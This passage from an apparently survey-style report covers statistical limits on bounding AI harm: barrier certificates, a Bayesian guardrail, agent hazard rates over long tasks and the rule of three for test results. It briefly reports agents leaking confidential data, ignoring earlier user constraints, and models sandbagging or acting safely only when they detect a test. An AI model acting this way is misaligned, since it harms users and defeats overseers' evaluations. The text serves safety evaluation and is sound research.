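A barrier certificate may greatly overstate the risk. In an example from Chen and colleagues, each step multiplies the system's state by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5. The state starts at −0.9 and is unsafe if it leaves the range from −1 to 1. The exact probability that this happens within 50 steps is 23.2%, but the best earlier bound in their comparison was 59.0%.

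The new certificate removes an unnecessary restriction related to the unsafe states, but lowers the best bound only to 58.9%. Its main advantage is that it worked for every parameter setting tested, whereas each of the two older methods worked only for some. At one setting, the new bound was 59% and the older one was 74%. In a second example, the new method was no better than the existing ones.

In the first example, the result is practically the same for an unlimited run. The function |x|⁵ is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value falls by about 5% per step. It starts at 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 59%. Unlike the battery's charge, the state tends to shrink towards zero, away from the unsafe states. The system has a 19.4% chance of becoming unsafe in the first step alone, which is most of the 23.2% chance over all 50 steps.

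When a certificate gives a high bound, engineers need to know whether the system is dangerous or the certificate is loose. To help answer this, Xue and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability of staying safe. For a model of predator and prey populations, they proved that the probability of staying within the safe region for 50 steps is at most 82.0%. A simulation gave 81.4%, while an older method could only prove a limit of 94.5%. If a regulator required 95%, this proof would show that no certificate could meet the requirement for that system. The new method also works when the safe region has no outer limit, a case in which most polynomials could not be used before.

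Failing to find a certificate does not prove that none exists. In another example from Cao and colleagues, a search failed to certify a success probability of 60%, but succeeded for 85% and 90% once the researchers allowed more complex polynomials. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that a polynomial certificate always exists if the true risk over a finite period is strictly below the required limit. The proof covers systems in continuous time with a bounded safe region, a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction. If the system's dynamics are also polynomial, a search through increasingly complex polynomials will eventually find a certificate, but nobody can tell in advance how complex it must be.

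Even a perfect certificate can't make an unsafe system stay safe for longer. One of Xue's examples is a particle that moves randomly between two boundaries at −1 and 1, with no tendency to return to the middle. Starting from the centre, it has about a 37% chance of not touching a boundary within one unit of time. By Xue's exact formula, this chance shrinks exponentially with time, to about one in 180,000 after ten units.

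*Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) studies systems in which some influences are random and others have no known probabilities. One example is a water tank with random rainfall and a monthly demand that can take any value in a given range. The method assumes that the influences without known probabilities always take their worst possible values. Guaranteed safe AI may need to model human behaviour this way.

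An adversary makes a lifetime bound harder to prove. In one framework, the adversary chooses again after each random event, so a condition that limits a function's average rise in one step does not automatically extend to many steps. It provably does extend if the system and the function have certain convexity properties. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most the function's starting value divided by its lowest value in the unsafe region.

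The paper also compares adding up the risk of each step with bounding the risk of the whole path at once. In its example, a level can change by up to 0.2 per step, and any level above 20 is unsafe. To keep the risk over four steps below 25%, adding up the steps requires a starting level of at most 1, while bounding the whole path allows up to 4.6. Both limits are extremely cautious, because the level can rise by at most 0.8 in four steps, so any start below 19.2 would stay under 20.

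### Learning about the world while acting in it

Barrier certificates require a model of the system's dynamics. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues learns about the world from data while the agent acts. In its guarantee, δ is the chance that the harm estimates are ever too low, and the threshold C is the highest estimated probability of harm that the guardrail allows for an action. The total risk includes δ only once but includes C for every action.

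The proof that δ covers all time steps also uses Ville's inequality. The guardrail gives each theory about the world a prior weight and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. If the true theory has weight w, then 1/w is a supermartingale, meaning its expected value never rises as real-world data arrive. By Ville's inequality, the chance that 1/w ever rises to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

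Designers can use this to work out which theories the guardrail has to keep. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of one in 1,000 and δ is 1%. Its weight will then probably never fall below one in 100,000. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is more than a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than one in 100,000, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 99%. As long as it does, the highest harm estimate in the set is at least the true probability of harm, for every possible action at every time step.

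After N actions, the probability of any harm is at most δ + NC, a bound that grows without limit if the threshold C stays the same. For an unlimited run, C would have to fall over time, for example to 6ε/(π²t²) for the action at step t. The probability of ever causing harm would then be at most δ + ε.

If the threshold keeps falling while every available action has some fixed minimum risk, the guardrail will eventually block all of them and the agent will have to stop. The agent can run forever only if some actions are practically free of risk or have risks that also fall fast enough.

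The lifetime guarantee depends on correct records of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when someone records harm. While the recording works, the data cannot distinguish the two. If it fails, the data will favour the theory about records, and the true theory, the one about harm, may lose most of its weight. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm, the agent can therefore avoid the first act of tampering. This does not protect against a recording system that breaks down by itself, which is a realistic problem over many years.

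### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on the ten-armed gambling machine described earlier. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features increase the average payout. The agent starts with equal weights for all 1,024 possible lists and learns from the payouts. It prefers arms with a high expected payout, which are often the most likely to cause an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 actions.

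The earlier figure of 0.93 for a whole episode came from a harm probability of 0.1 per action. To keep the episode's risk below 1%, C would have to be about 0.0004. Even then, an agent that played forever would almost certainly cause an explosion, because the payouts follow a normal distribution and every arm can produce a payout above the limit.

In this small test, the performance of the guardrail based on the lifetime guarantee depended strongly on α. With α close to zero, where the theoretical guarantee is strong, it kept many theories and blocked almost every action, so explosions were few but payouts were low. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that uses a weighted average of all theories' harm estimates. With the simpler guardrail, there were no explosions at low thresholds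 and many at higher ones.

The researchers also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For large values of α, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees, but the good overall result came from less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 50%, the estimate was usually too low. A guardrail that is accurate for most actions may therefore still underestimate the risk of the most dangerous ones, so an operator should check its estimates for high-risk actions separately.

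These tests used exact calculations with 1,024 possible lists. For a realistic world model, the designers would have to approximate the weights, probably with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the errors from this approximation as an open problem and ask how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit flaws in the risk estimates. The guarantee does not cover these errors. An approximation could be wrong in a new way for each action, so the errors' contribution to the total may grow with the number of actions.

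### Copies that share data and copies that learn alone

Bengio and colleagues analyse a single stream of observations. When we extend their result to a fleet of copies, the total for δ depends on whether the copies pool their data.

Suppose first that all copies send their observations to one shared record, and the guardrail computes one set of weights from it. There is only one supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the harm estimates are high enough for all copies at all times. Several copies can act at the same time because the guarantee covers every action at each time step. A copy can also use an older version of the shared record, since the guarantee held at that earlier point too. If the fleet takes N actions in total, the probability of any harm is at most δ + NC.

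Suppose that each of K copies learns only from its own observations. Each copy then has its own set of weights and can lose track of the true theory with probability up to δ. By the union bound, the chance that this happens to at least one copy is at most Kδ, so the any-harm probability is at most Kδ + NC. If the copies' observations are independent, we can replace Kδ with 1 − (1 − δ)ᴷ. If all copies receive identical observations, they fail together, and we can replace Kδ with δ.

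The table compares the two arrangements for 1,000 copies, assuming that each set of weights fails with probability exactly 1%.

| | Pooled data | Separate, independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one copy has invalid estimates | 1% | 99.996% |
| Expected number of copies with invalid estimates | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that all copies have invalid estimates | 1% | practically zero |

Pooling is much better if a single harm would be catastrophic, but it makes a simultaneous failure of the whole fleet more likely. It also spreads any false observation to every copy.

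K copies that learn separately can have the same bound on their total failure probability as a pooled fleet if each uses δ/K instead of δ. With 1,000 copies and a total of 1%, each copy's failure probability can be at most 0.001%. In the earlier example, α would then have to be below one in 100 million instead of one in 100,000. Each guardrail would keep more theories and block more harmless actions, and it would have only a thousandth of the fleet's data to rule theories out.

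The same calculation applies to successive versions of a system. If developers discard the weights and start again with each new version, each version adds another δ to the limit on the chance of at least one failure. With a δ of 1%, that limit is 10% after ten versions and 100% after 100. Developers who plan to release new versions indefinitely could reduce δ on the same schedule as before, or carry the old weights over.

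If the true theory is not among the candidates, its prior weight is zero and the guarantee does not apply. Neither pooling nor a smaller δ helps, and every copy with the same list of theories has the same gap.

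## Failure rates measured over long AI agent tasks

Developers often test AI agents on short tasks and then use them for longer ones. The simplest way to estimate the risk of a longer task is to assume a constant hazard rate. Under this assumption, an agent with a 90% chance of getting through one hour of work has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of getting through eight. Few researchers have measured harm over long tasks, so most evidence about this assumption comes from studies of how often agents fail to complete their work.

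### A half-life for AI agents

The most widely used data come from METR's software tests. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attempt 170 tasks that take skilled humans between about a second and 30 hours. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

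Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these results. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with horizon T has a probability of 2^(−t/T) of completing a task of length t.

If a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to get every one of them right, doubling the task's length would square the probability of success. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would then complete 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks.

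The formula also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. Humans completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

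These hazards are measured per minute a human would need for the task, not per minute the agent runs. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that AI agents are usually much faster than humans at the tasks they complete. We therefore can't directly compare a two-hour half-life with a certificate that limits the risk per hour of running time.

### Evidence for a falling hazard

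Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

e^(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. It falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones and about 0.37 for humans.

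Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because k was below 1 for every model. The table shows the difference between a constant and a declining hazard rate for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human task time | Success with constant hazard (k = 1) | Success with falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
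| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 6 minutes | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6.3% |

An agent with a falling hazard does better on long tasks but worse on short ones than an agent with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the constant-hazard agent.

Such estimates at high reliability are very uncertain. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for another seven, but according to Ord, its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) tried about a dozen methods and found that several, including these two curves, predicted held-out tasks about equally well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, but its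 whole suite has only about 230.

Agents also sometimes fail very easy tasks, and these failures affect the entire fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The better results on short tasks made the curve steeper, which lowered the estimated success rate on long tasks.

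### Tasks of mixed difficulty

The fitted curves compare different tasks, such as one that takes a human an hour and another that takes eight, rather than following the hazard from the start of a task to its end. In a reply to Hamilton and Ord, Zhao shows that the same falling curve can arise even if the hazard stays constant within each task.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one.

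| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The last column shows the percentage drop in the overall success rate compared with tasks one hour shorter. It falls from 30% to 11% because the hard tasks fail first. By the eighth hour, almost all runs still going are on easy tasks, so the apparent hazard is close to 10%. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour results has a k of about 0.7, within the range Hamilton found, even though k is exactly 1 for every task.

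METR's tasks do vary in this way, as the agreement between repeated runs suggested, and Ord had mentioned the problem in a footnote to the original proposal. Zhao showed that if tasks differ only in a constant factor that multiplies their hazard, the k of the fitted Weibull curve is only a lower limit for the k within each task. A measured k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise during a task.

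Suppose an operator can restart an agent without losing its progress, and each restart resets the hazard to its starting level. Regular restarts then reduce the risk if the hazard rises with running time, and have no effect if it is constant. If the hazard falls with running time, restarts increase the risk because each one returns the agent to its riskiest phase.

### Repeated runs of the same task

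Zhao uses METR's repeated runs to test whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as a single run of a two-hour task with the same hazard. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and two runs both succeed on 81% of the easy one-hour tasks and 25% of the hard ones. The average is 53%, the same as the success rate for single runs of two-hour tasks with the same mix of hazards. This equality holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks.

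Single-run tasks with the same success rate are more than twice as long if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises. For a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k, the ratio of the two lengths is 2^(1/k), which is 4 when k = 0.5 and about 1.4 when k = 2.

Zhao applied this test to METR's original data, using pairs of runs from different batches. For the five models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the ratio was between 1.18 and 1.35, and all five 95% confidence intervals were entirely below 2, which suggests that the hazard rises. If the hazard clearly fell for a model, we would expect its interval to be entirely above 2, but no model had such an interval in any of Zhao's main analyses.

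The evidence is weaker in the larger task suite that METR now uses for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With all tasks included, nine of the ten most capable models showed a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed humans, none of the ten did. With only the tasks whose length METR had estimated, none of the six models with enough data showed one either. These differences could come from the mix of tasks or from errors in the human times. According to METR, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual human timings within a factor of three.

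Several assumptions are necessary to interpret these results as hazards within a task:

- Once we account for a task's difficulty, its runs have to be independent. A shared infrastructure fault would make runs agree more often, so the hazard would seem to rise even if it did not.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length, including among the tasks that METR chose to repeat.
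- The overall success curve needs to have the logistic shape that METR uses.
- The first hour of an eight-hour task has to resemble a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Nobody can check it with METR's data, because no task appears at more than one length.

If the prefix assumption is wrong, the results may mean only that a task's difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it. The agent's hazard rate might then be constant throughout each task.

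### The same task at different lengths

Researchers can avoid the prefix assumption by lengthening a single task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long list of words, each with an assigned number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Each turn was equally hard, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

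The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, and accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. This is direct evidence of a rising hazard, because a hazard rate is calculated only from runs that have not yet failed. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the history, accuracy fell further. Models that reason before answering did not show this further drop, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

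*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs of nine models on four types of artificial task, with up to 32 steps. For each of the 36 pairs of model and task type, it compared three shapes for the decline in success: geometric decay (a constant hazard per step), a sudden drop at some length, and a straight line. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 pairs. The paper did not test a curve with a gradually changing hazard, such as a Weibull curve, which might have fitted better still.

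Some results differ greatly from a constant hazard. In one type of task, the agent follows a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B completed all chains of two and four steps, 87% of those with eight steps and 13% of those with 16. With a constant hazard, 87% at eight steps would imply 76% at 16. A developer who tested only chains of up to four steps would have seen no failures. The models are several generations old, so today's agents may fail much later.

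Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. The drop is weaker evidence of that than the experiment with corrected histories. Agents rarely recovered from their first mistake, so the last third includes many runs that had already gone wrong, and average accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed the same.

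Mixed difficulty also affects Mittal's forecast for longer tasks. Mittal projects a 24% success rate at 100 steps from an average reliability of 61% per step, although 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. An overall rate of 24% is possible only if some models are almost perfectly reliable on some tasks.

### Failing a task and causing harm

Task failure rates don't provide an upper or lower limit on the probability of harm, because an agent may give up on a task without causing harm or cause harm while completing one.

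Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models harm as one of several ways in which a run can end. After each attempt, the agent may have completed its task, stopped safely or done something outside its authorised limits. Otherwise, it tries again. If e is the probability per attempt of an unauthorised effect and h is the probability per attempt that the run ends for any reason, the probability of an unauthorised effect within K attempts is

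(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ)

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm on each attempt at a task and may make up to 1,000 attempts. If it never completes the task and never gives up, the probability that it causes harm during the run is 63%. If each attempt also has a 9.9% chance of ending the run safely, because the agent finishes or stops, that probability is 1%. Training an agent to give up sooner could therefore make it safer even if it fails to complete more tasks.

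Published tests rarely include the data needed to estimate these probabilities. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of AI agents and found none that reported all of it. In 79 of them, the results did not show whether an agent had run out of attempts or failed in another way.

Measured harm rates depend heavily on the type of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet and looked for safety violations, such as sending confidential data to outsiders. They found violations in 3% of the debugging runs, 4% of the system administration runs, 80% of the data handling runs and 100% of the research and communication runs. The overall rate of 52% would therefore be a poor forecast for an operator with a different mix of tasks. Some rates may be too high, because the runs were labelled without a way to check whether an email contained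 confidential data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will eventually commit a safety violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from the design of their model, in which a violation is the only way a run can permanently end. Real agents can also finish their task, which ends the risk of a violation during that task.

### Harm in short and long episodes

Extrapolating from short episodes can overstate the risk of long ones. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes tests in which an attacker adapts to the agent's responses. With a four-turn limit, 43.3% of episodes were unsafe. If the hazard per turn were constant, a ten-turn limit would raise this to 76%, but the measured rate was only 49.4%. Mixed difficulty could explain the gap, since some scenarios may cause unsafe behaviour almost immediately and others almost never. Episodes that ended before the limit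 would also reduce the effect of raising it. The increase was much larger for failures involving accumulated errors, where the unsafe share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

Short tests can also miss most of the risk. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) studied whether agents overlook safety constraints that a user stated much earlier. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a file before deleting it. After some unrelated conversation, the user tells the agent to resume the task and delete the file. In the long version, the unrelated conversation has 56 to 160 messages, none of them malicious.

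The researchers tested 103 such scenarios five times each, with a short or long history, and with or without a reminder of the constraint. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but violated the constraint.

| | With reminder | Without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A long history and a missing reminder together made a violation about 12 times as likely, though neither increased the risk by itself. Shen and colleagues call it GHOST when an agent with a long history completes a task safely with the reminder but unsafely without it. This happened in 11.5% of the paired runs for GPT-5.5 and in 6.8% to 27.8% across the seven models tested. A test that measures only task completion would have counted the unsafe runs as successes, since the agent still completed the task.

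Suppose an agent receives ten such requests without reminders and the outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one violation is 10% at the 1.0% rate for short histories and 73% at the 12.4% rate for long histories. This calculation counts risky requests rather than all messages because harmless messages cause no violations themselves, though a hundred of them may make the next risky request more dangerous. The study compared only two history lengths, so it does not show how quickly the risk grows between them or whether it keeps growing in longer histories.

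The researchers largely prevented the problem with software that stores each constraint, repeats it when the task resumes and checks the agent's actions before they take effect. With this protection, GPT-5.5 completed no tasks unsafely in the long-history test without reminders, and the share it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

These results limit how developers can use a harm bound from short episodes. If the risk in each one-hour episode is at most p, the total risk across eight separate episodes is at most 8p by the union bound. This calculation is not valid for a single eight-hour episode, because its later hours begin with a long history that may include mistakes. The true risk may be far below 8p if the hazard falls over time, or above 8p if it rises. The developer therefore needs either a bound for the whole eight-hour episode or a bound for each hour that is conditional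 on what happened before it.

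## How small a failure rate testing can show

Developers can test an AI system on many episodes and count the harms, but a rare harm may never occur in the test. If they see no harms, they can still put an upper bound on the harm rate of about three divided by the number of episodes. This bound is far too weak for a large fleet, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each episode.

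### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent test episodes without causing harm. If its probability of harm is p per episode, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can exclude every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/n.

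Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without deaths or complications. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can only conclude that its risk is below about 3%.

The same applies to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all may still comply with up to 0.57% of such requests. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts, all refused. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change our estimate of a model's harm rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure reduce the odds that it is 1% by a factor of 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the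 same result reduces the odds that it is 0.1% by only 23%.

A safe system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate equals the limit the testers want to show, it has only a 5% chance of a clean record. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about 1/28 of the limit.

Testers can allow some failures if they run more episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies learned by trial and error, gives the number of episodes needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The test needs 45 episodes if it allows no failures, 77 if it allows one, 105 if it allows two and 132 if it allows three. Testers must choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If they plan 45 episodes and extend the test to 77 only when they see one failure, a system with a 5% failure rate passes about 14.5% of the time instead of 10%.

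Adding up several such limits exaggerates the total risk, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose an agent performs ten different jobs every night, and each job has passed 1,000 independent tests. The rule of three limits the risk of each job to 0.3%, so the ten limits add up to 3%. But if the ten risks added up to 3%, the chance of passing all 10,000 tests would be practically zero. Taken together, the tests limit the sum of the risks to 0.3%.

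### Testing for a whole deployment

By the union bound, the total risk over N episodes is at most R if the risk in each episode is at most R/N. To show this by testing alone, 3/n must be no larger than R/N, so the number of clean trials must be at least

n = 3N/R

The table gives this number as a multiple of the planned deployment.

| Acceptable total risk R | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
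|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 times the deployment | 46 times |
| 1% | 300 times | 461 times |
| 0.1% | 3,000 times | 4,600 times |

To show that the total risk over a million episodes is at most 1%, the developer needs 300 million trials without a failure. If a billion users each hold one conversation a day, showing the same limit for a single day of use would require 300 billion test conversations without a failure.

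Experience after release is also too short. A fleet that has run for one year without harm has a record only as long as the coming year, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the expected number of harms in the coming year is three.

### Trials that repeat each other

The rule of three multiplies the chances that each trial ends well, so it requires independent trials. If the trials are correlated, we can use the beta-factor model to calculate how much evidence is lost. In the earlier example, testers run ten scenarios 100 times each. Suppose a share β of the risk comes from flaws that make every run of a scenario fail, while the rest arises separately in each run. A record with no failures then gives about as much evidence as 10 × (β + 100(1 − β)) independent trials without a failure.

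| β | Equivalent independent trials | Limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 505 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 109 | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The testers cannot estimate β from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. METR's software tests suggest that β may be high for some tasks, since repeated runs of one model on the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. Testing 1,000 different scenarios once each avoids the correlation between repeated runs.

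Published results often don't give the information needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one report of zero or near-zero results from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula. A reported rate of 0% without the number of trials is even less informative, because it might be 0.4% rounded down.

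Because copies of a model share their weights, a test of one copy is evidence about all of them. Testers can therefore collect 27 years of operation in one day by running 10,000 copies. But no copy would run for longer than a day, so testers would miss a flaw like the one in the Boeing 787's generator control units, which appeared only after 248 days of continuous power.

Trial results can also share a cause if the model detects that it is being tested. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations they detect. If a model behaves safely whenever it detects a test, a million clean trials are no better evidence than a few, because they all depend on the same detection.

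### The 1993 limits for critical software

Engineers encountered these limits when they began to use software to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system at that limit fails about once in ten billion hours. One copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take three times as long, with no failures.

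They considered several ways to shorten the test:

- **Faster testing.** If a system receives one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But flight control software receives at least ten inputs per second, so there is little idle time to skip.
- **Extrapolating from repairs.** Testers can remove bugs one by one and project how the failure rate will continue to fall. For one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.
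- **Backup programs.** If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and are independent, they fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years. They might then wrongly conclude that the programs are independent.

Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot feasibly demonstrate such low failure rates. Engineers would have to either accept weaker requirements that tests can confirm or give up on confirming the stricter ones by experiment.

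In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. They started from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. For a 99% chance of no failure in a whole deployment, the test must be 99 times as long as the deployment. A factor of 99 is smaller than the factor of 300 from the rule of three, but just as impractical for a large fleet.

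A program needs less testing if there is already strong evidence that it is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such evidence in developers' track records. If a development method has produced ten highly reliable products out of ten, and we had no earlier opinion of the method, the next product has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of being reliable too. That is useful evidence, but it leaves about an 8% chance that the product does not meet its requirement.

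They also found that repairing bugs has diminishing returns, because the most frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times that estimate. Each repair can introduce a new fault, so testers need a long run without failures after the last repair before they can trust the repaired system.

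Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no one could validate an extremely low failure rate for complex software until it had been in operation for a long time. They recommended designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on such rates. British nuclear guidelines, for example, barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

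In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that this message was still valid, but that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt could shift to the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct.

For AI systems, the program that checks trials for harm is often another language model. If it detects only half of all harms, and misses the others at random, the developer needs twice as many clean trials to show the same limit on the harm rate. If it never detects a certain type of harm, no number of clean trials can show a limit on the rate of that type. False alarms are also a problem in very large tests. With 300 million trials, a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 300 false reports for someone to investigate.

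### What a formal proof adds

A test covers only the cases that testers run, while a proof can cover every case that meets its premises. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine the two with software that tries to prove that a program behaves correctly on whole regions of its possible inputs, and samples only from the regions where it can't find a proof.

In their example, a safety monitor receives whole numbers, and small numbers are much more common than large ones. A single proof covers all numbers below 50, which make up 99.43% of inputs. The rest of the program is too difficult to prove correct, so testing is limited to numbers of 50 or more. Each test is then 176 times as informative as a test with an ordinary input. The proof reduces the number of clean runs needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion from about three billion to about 17 million.

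The calculation requires knowing how often each input occurs. If users send numbers of 50 or more ten times as often as expected, the limit on the failure rate becomes ten times higher. The method also applies to programs whose code an automated prover can analyse, but large neural networks are much harder to analyse this way.

A proof can limit the risk of a long deployment in a way that testing cannot. Littlewood and Strigini note that methods for avoiding faults provide evidence that a program is free of faults, rather than evidence for a particular non-zero failure rate. Any doubt about whether the program is free of faults counts only once, however long the program runs. When testing establishes a failure rate instead, the limit on the total risk grows with every episode.

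Part of that doubt is about the proof's premises. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish errors in the proof, which better tools can reduce, from differences between the real system and its formal description. Mechanical engineers allow for such differences by making parts stronger than the calculation requires. Software usually has no comparable safety margin, because a small change in its input can completely change the output.

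The rule of three also limits what direct tests of a proof's premises can show. Suppose a proof assumes that a sensor is never off by more than one metre. If engineers check 10,000 independent readings and find no larger error, up to three readings in 10,000 may still violate the assumption. A proof can still help by moving the doubt from a language model to a sensor, which engineers may understand better from physics. But Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was systematically recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

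### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead use each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a harmful answer, to forecast what will happen with many more queries.

The method has four steps:

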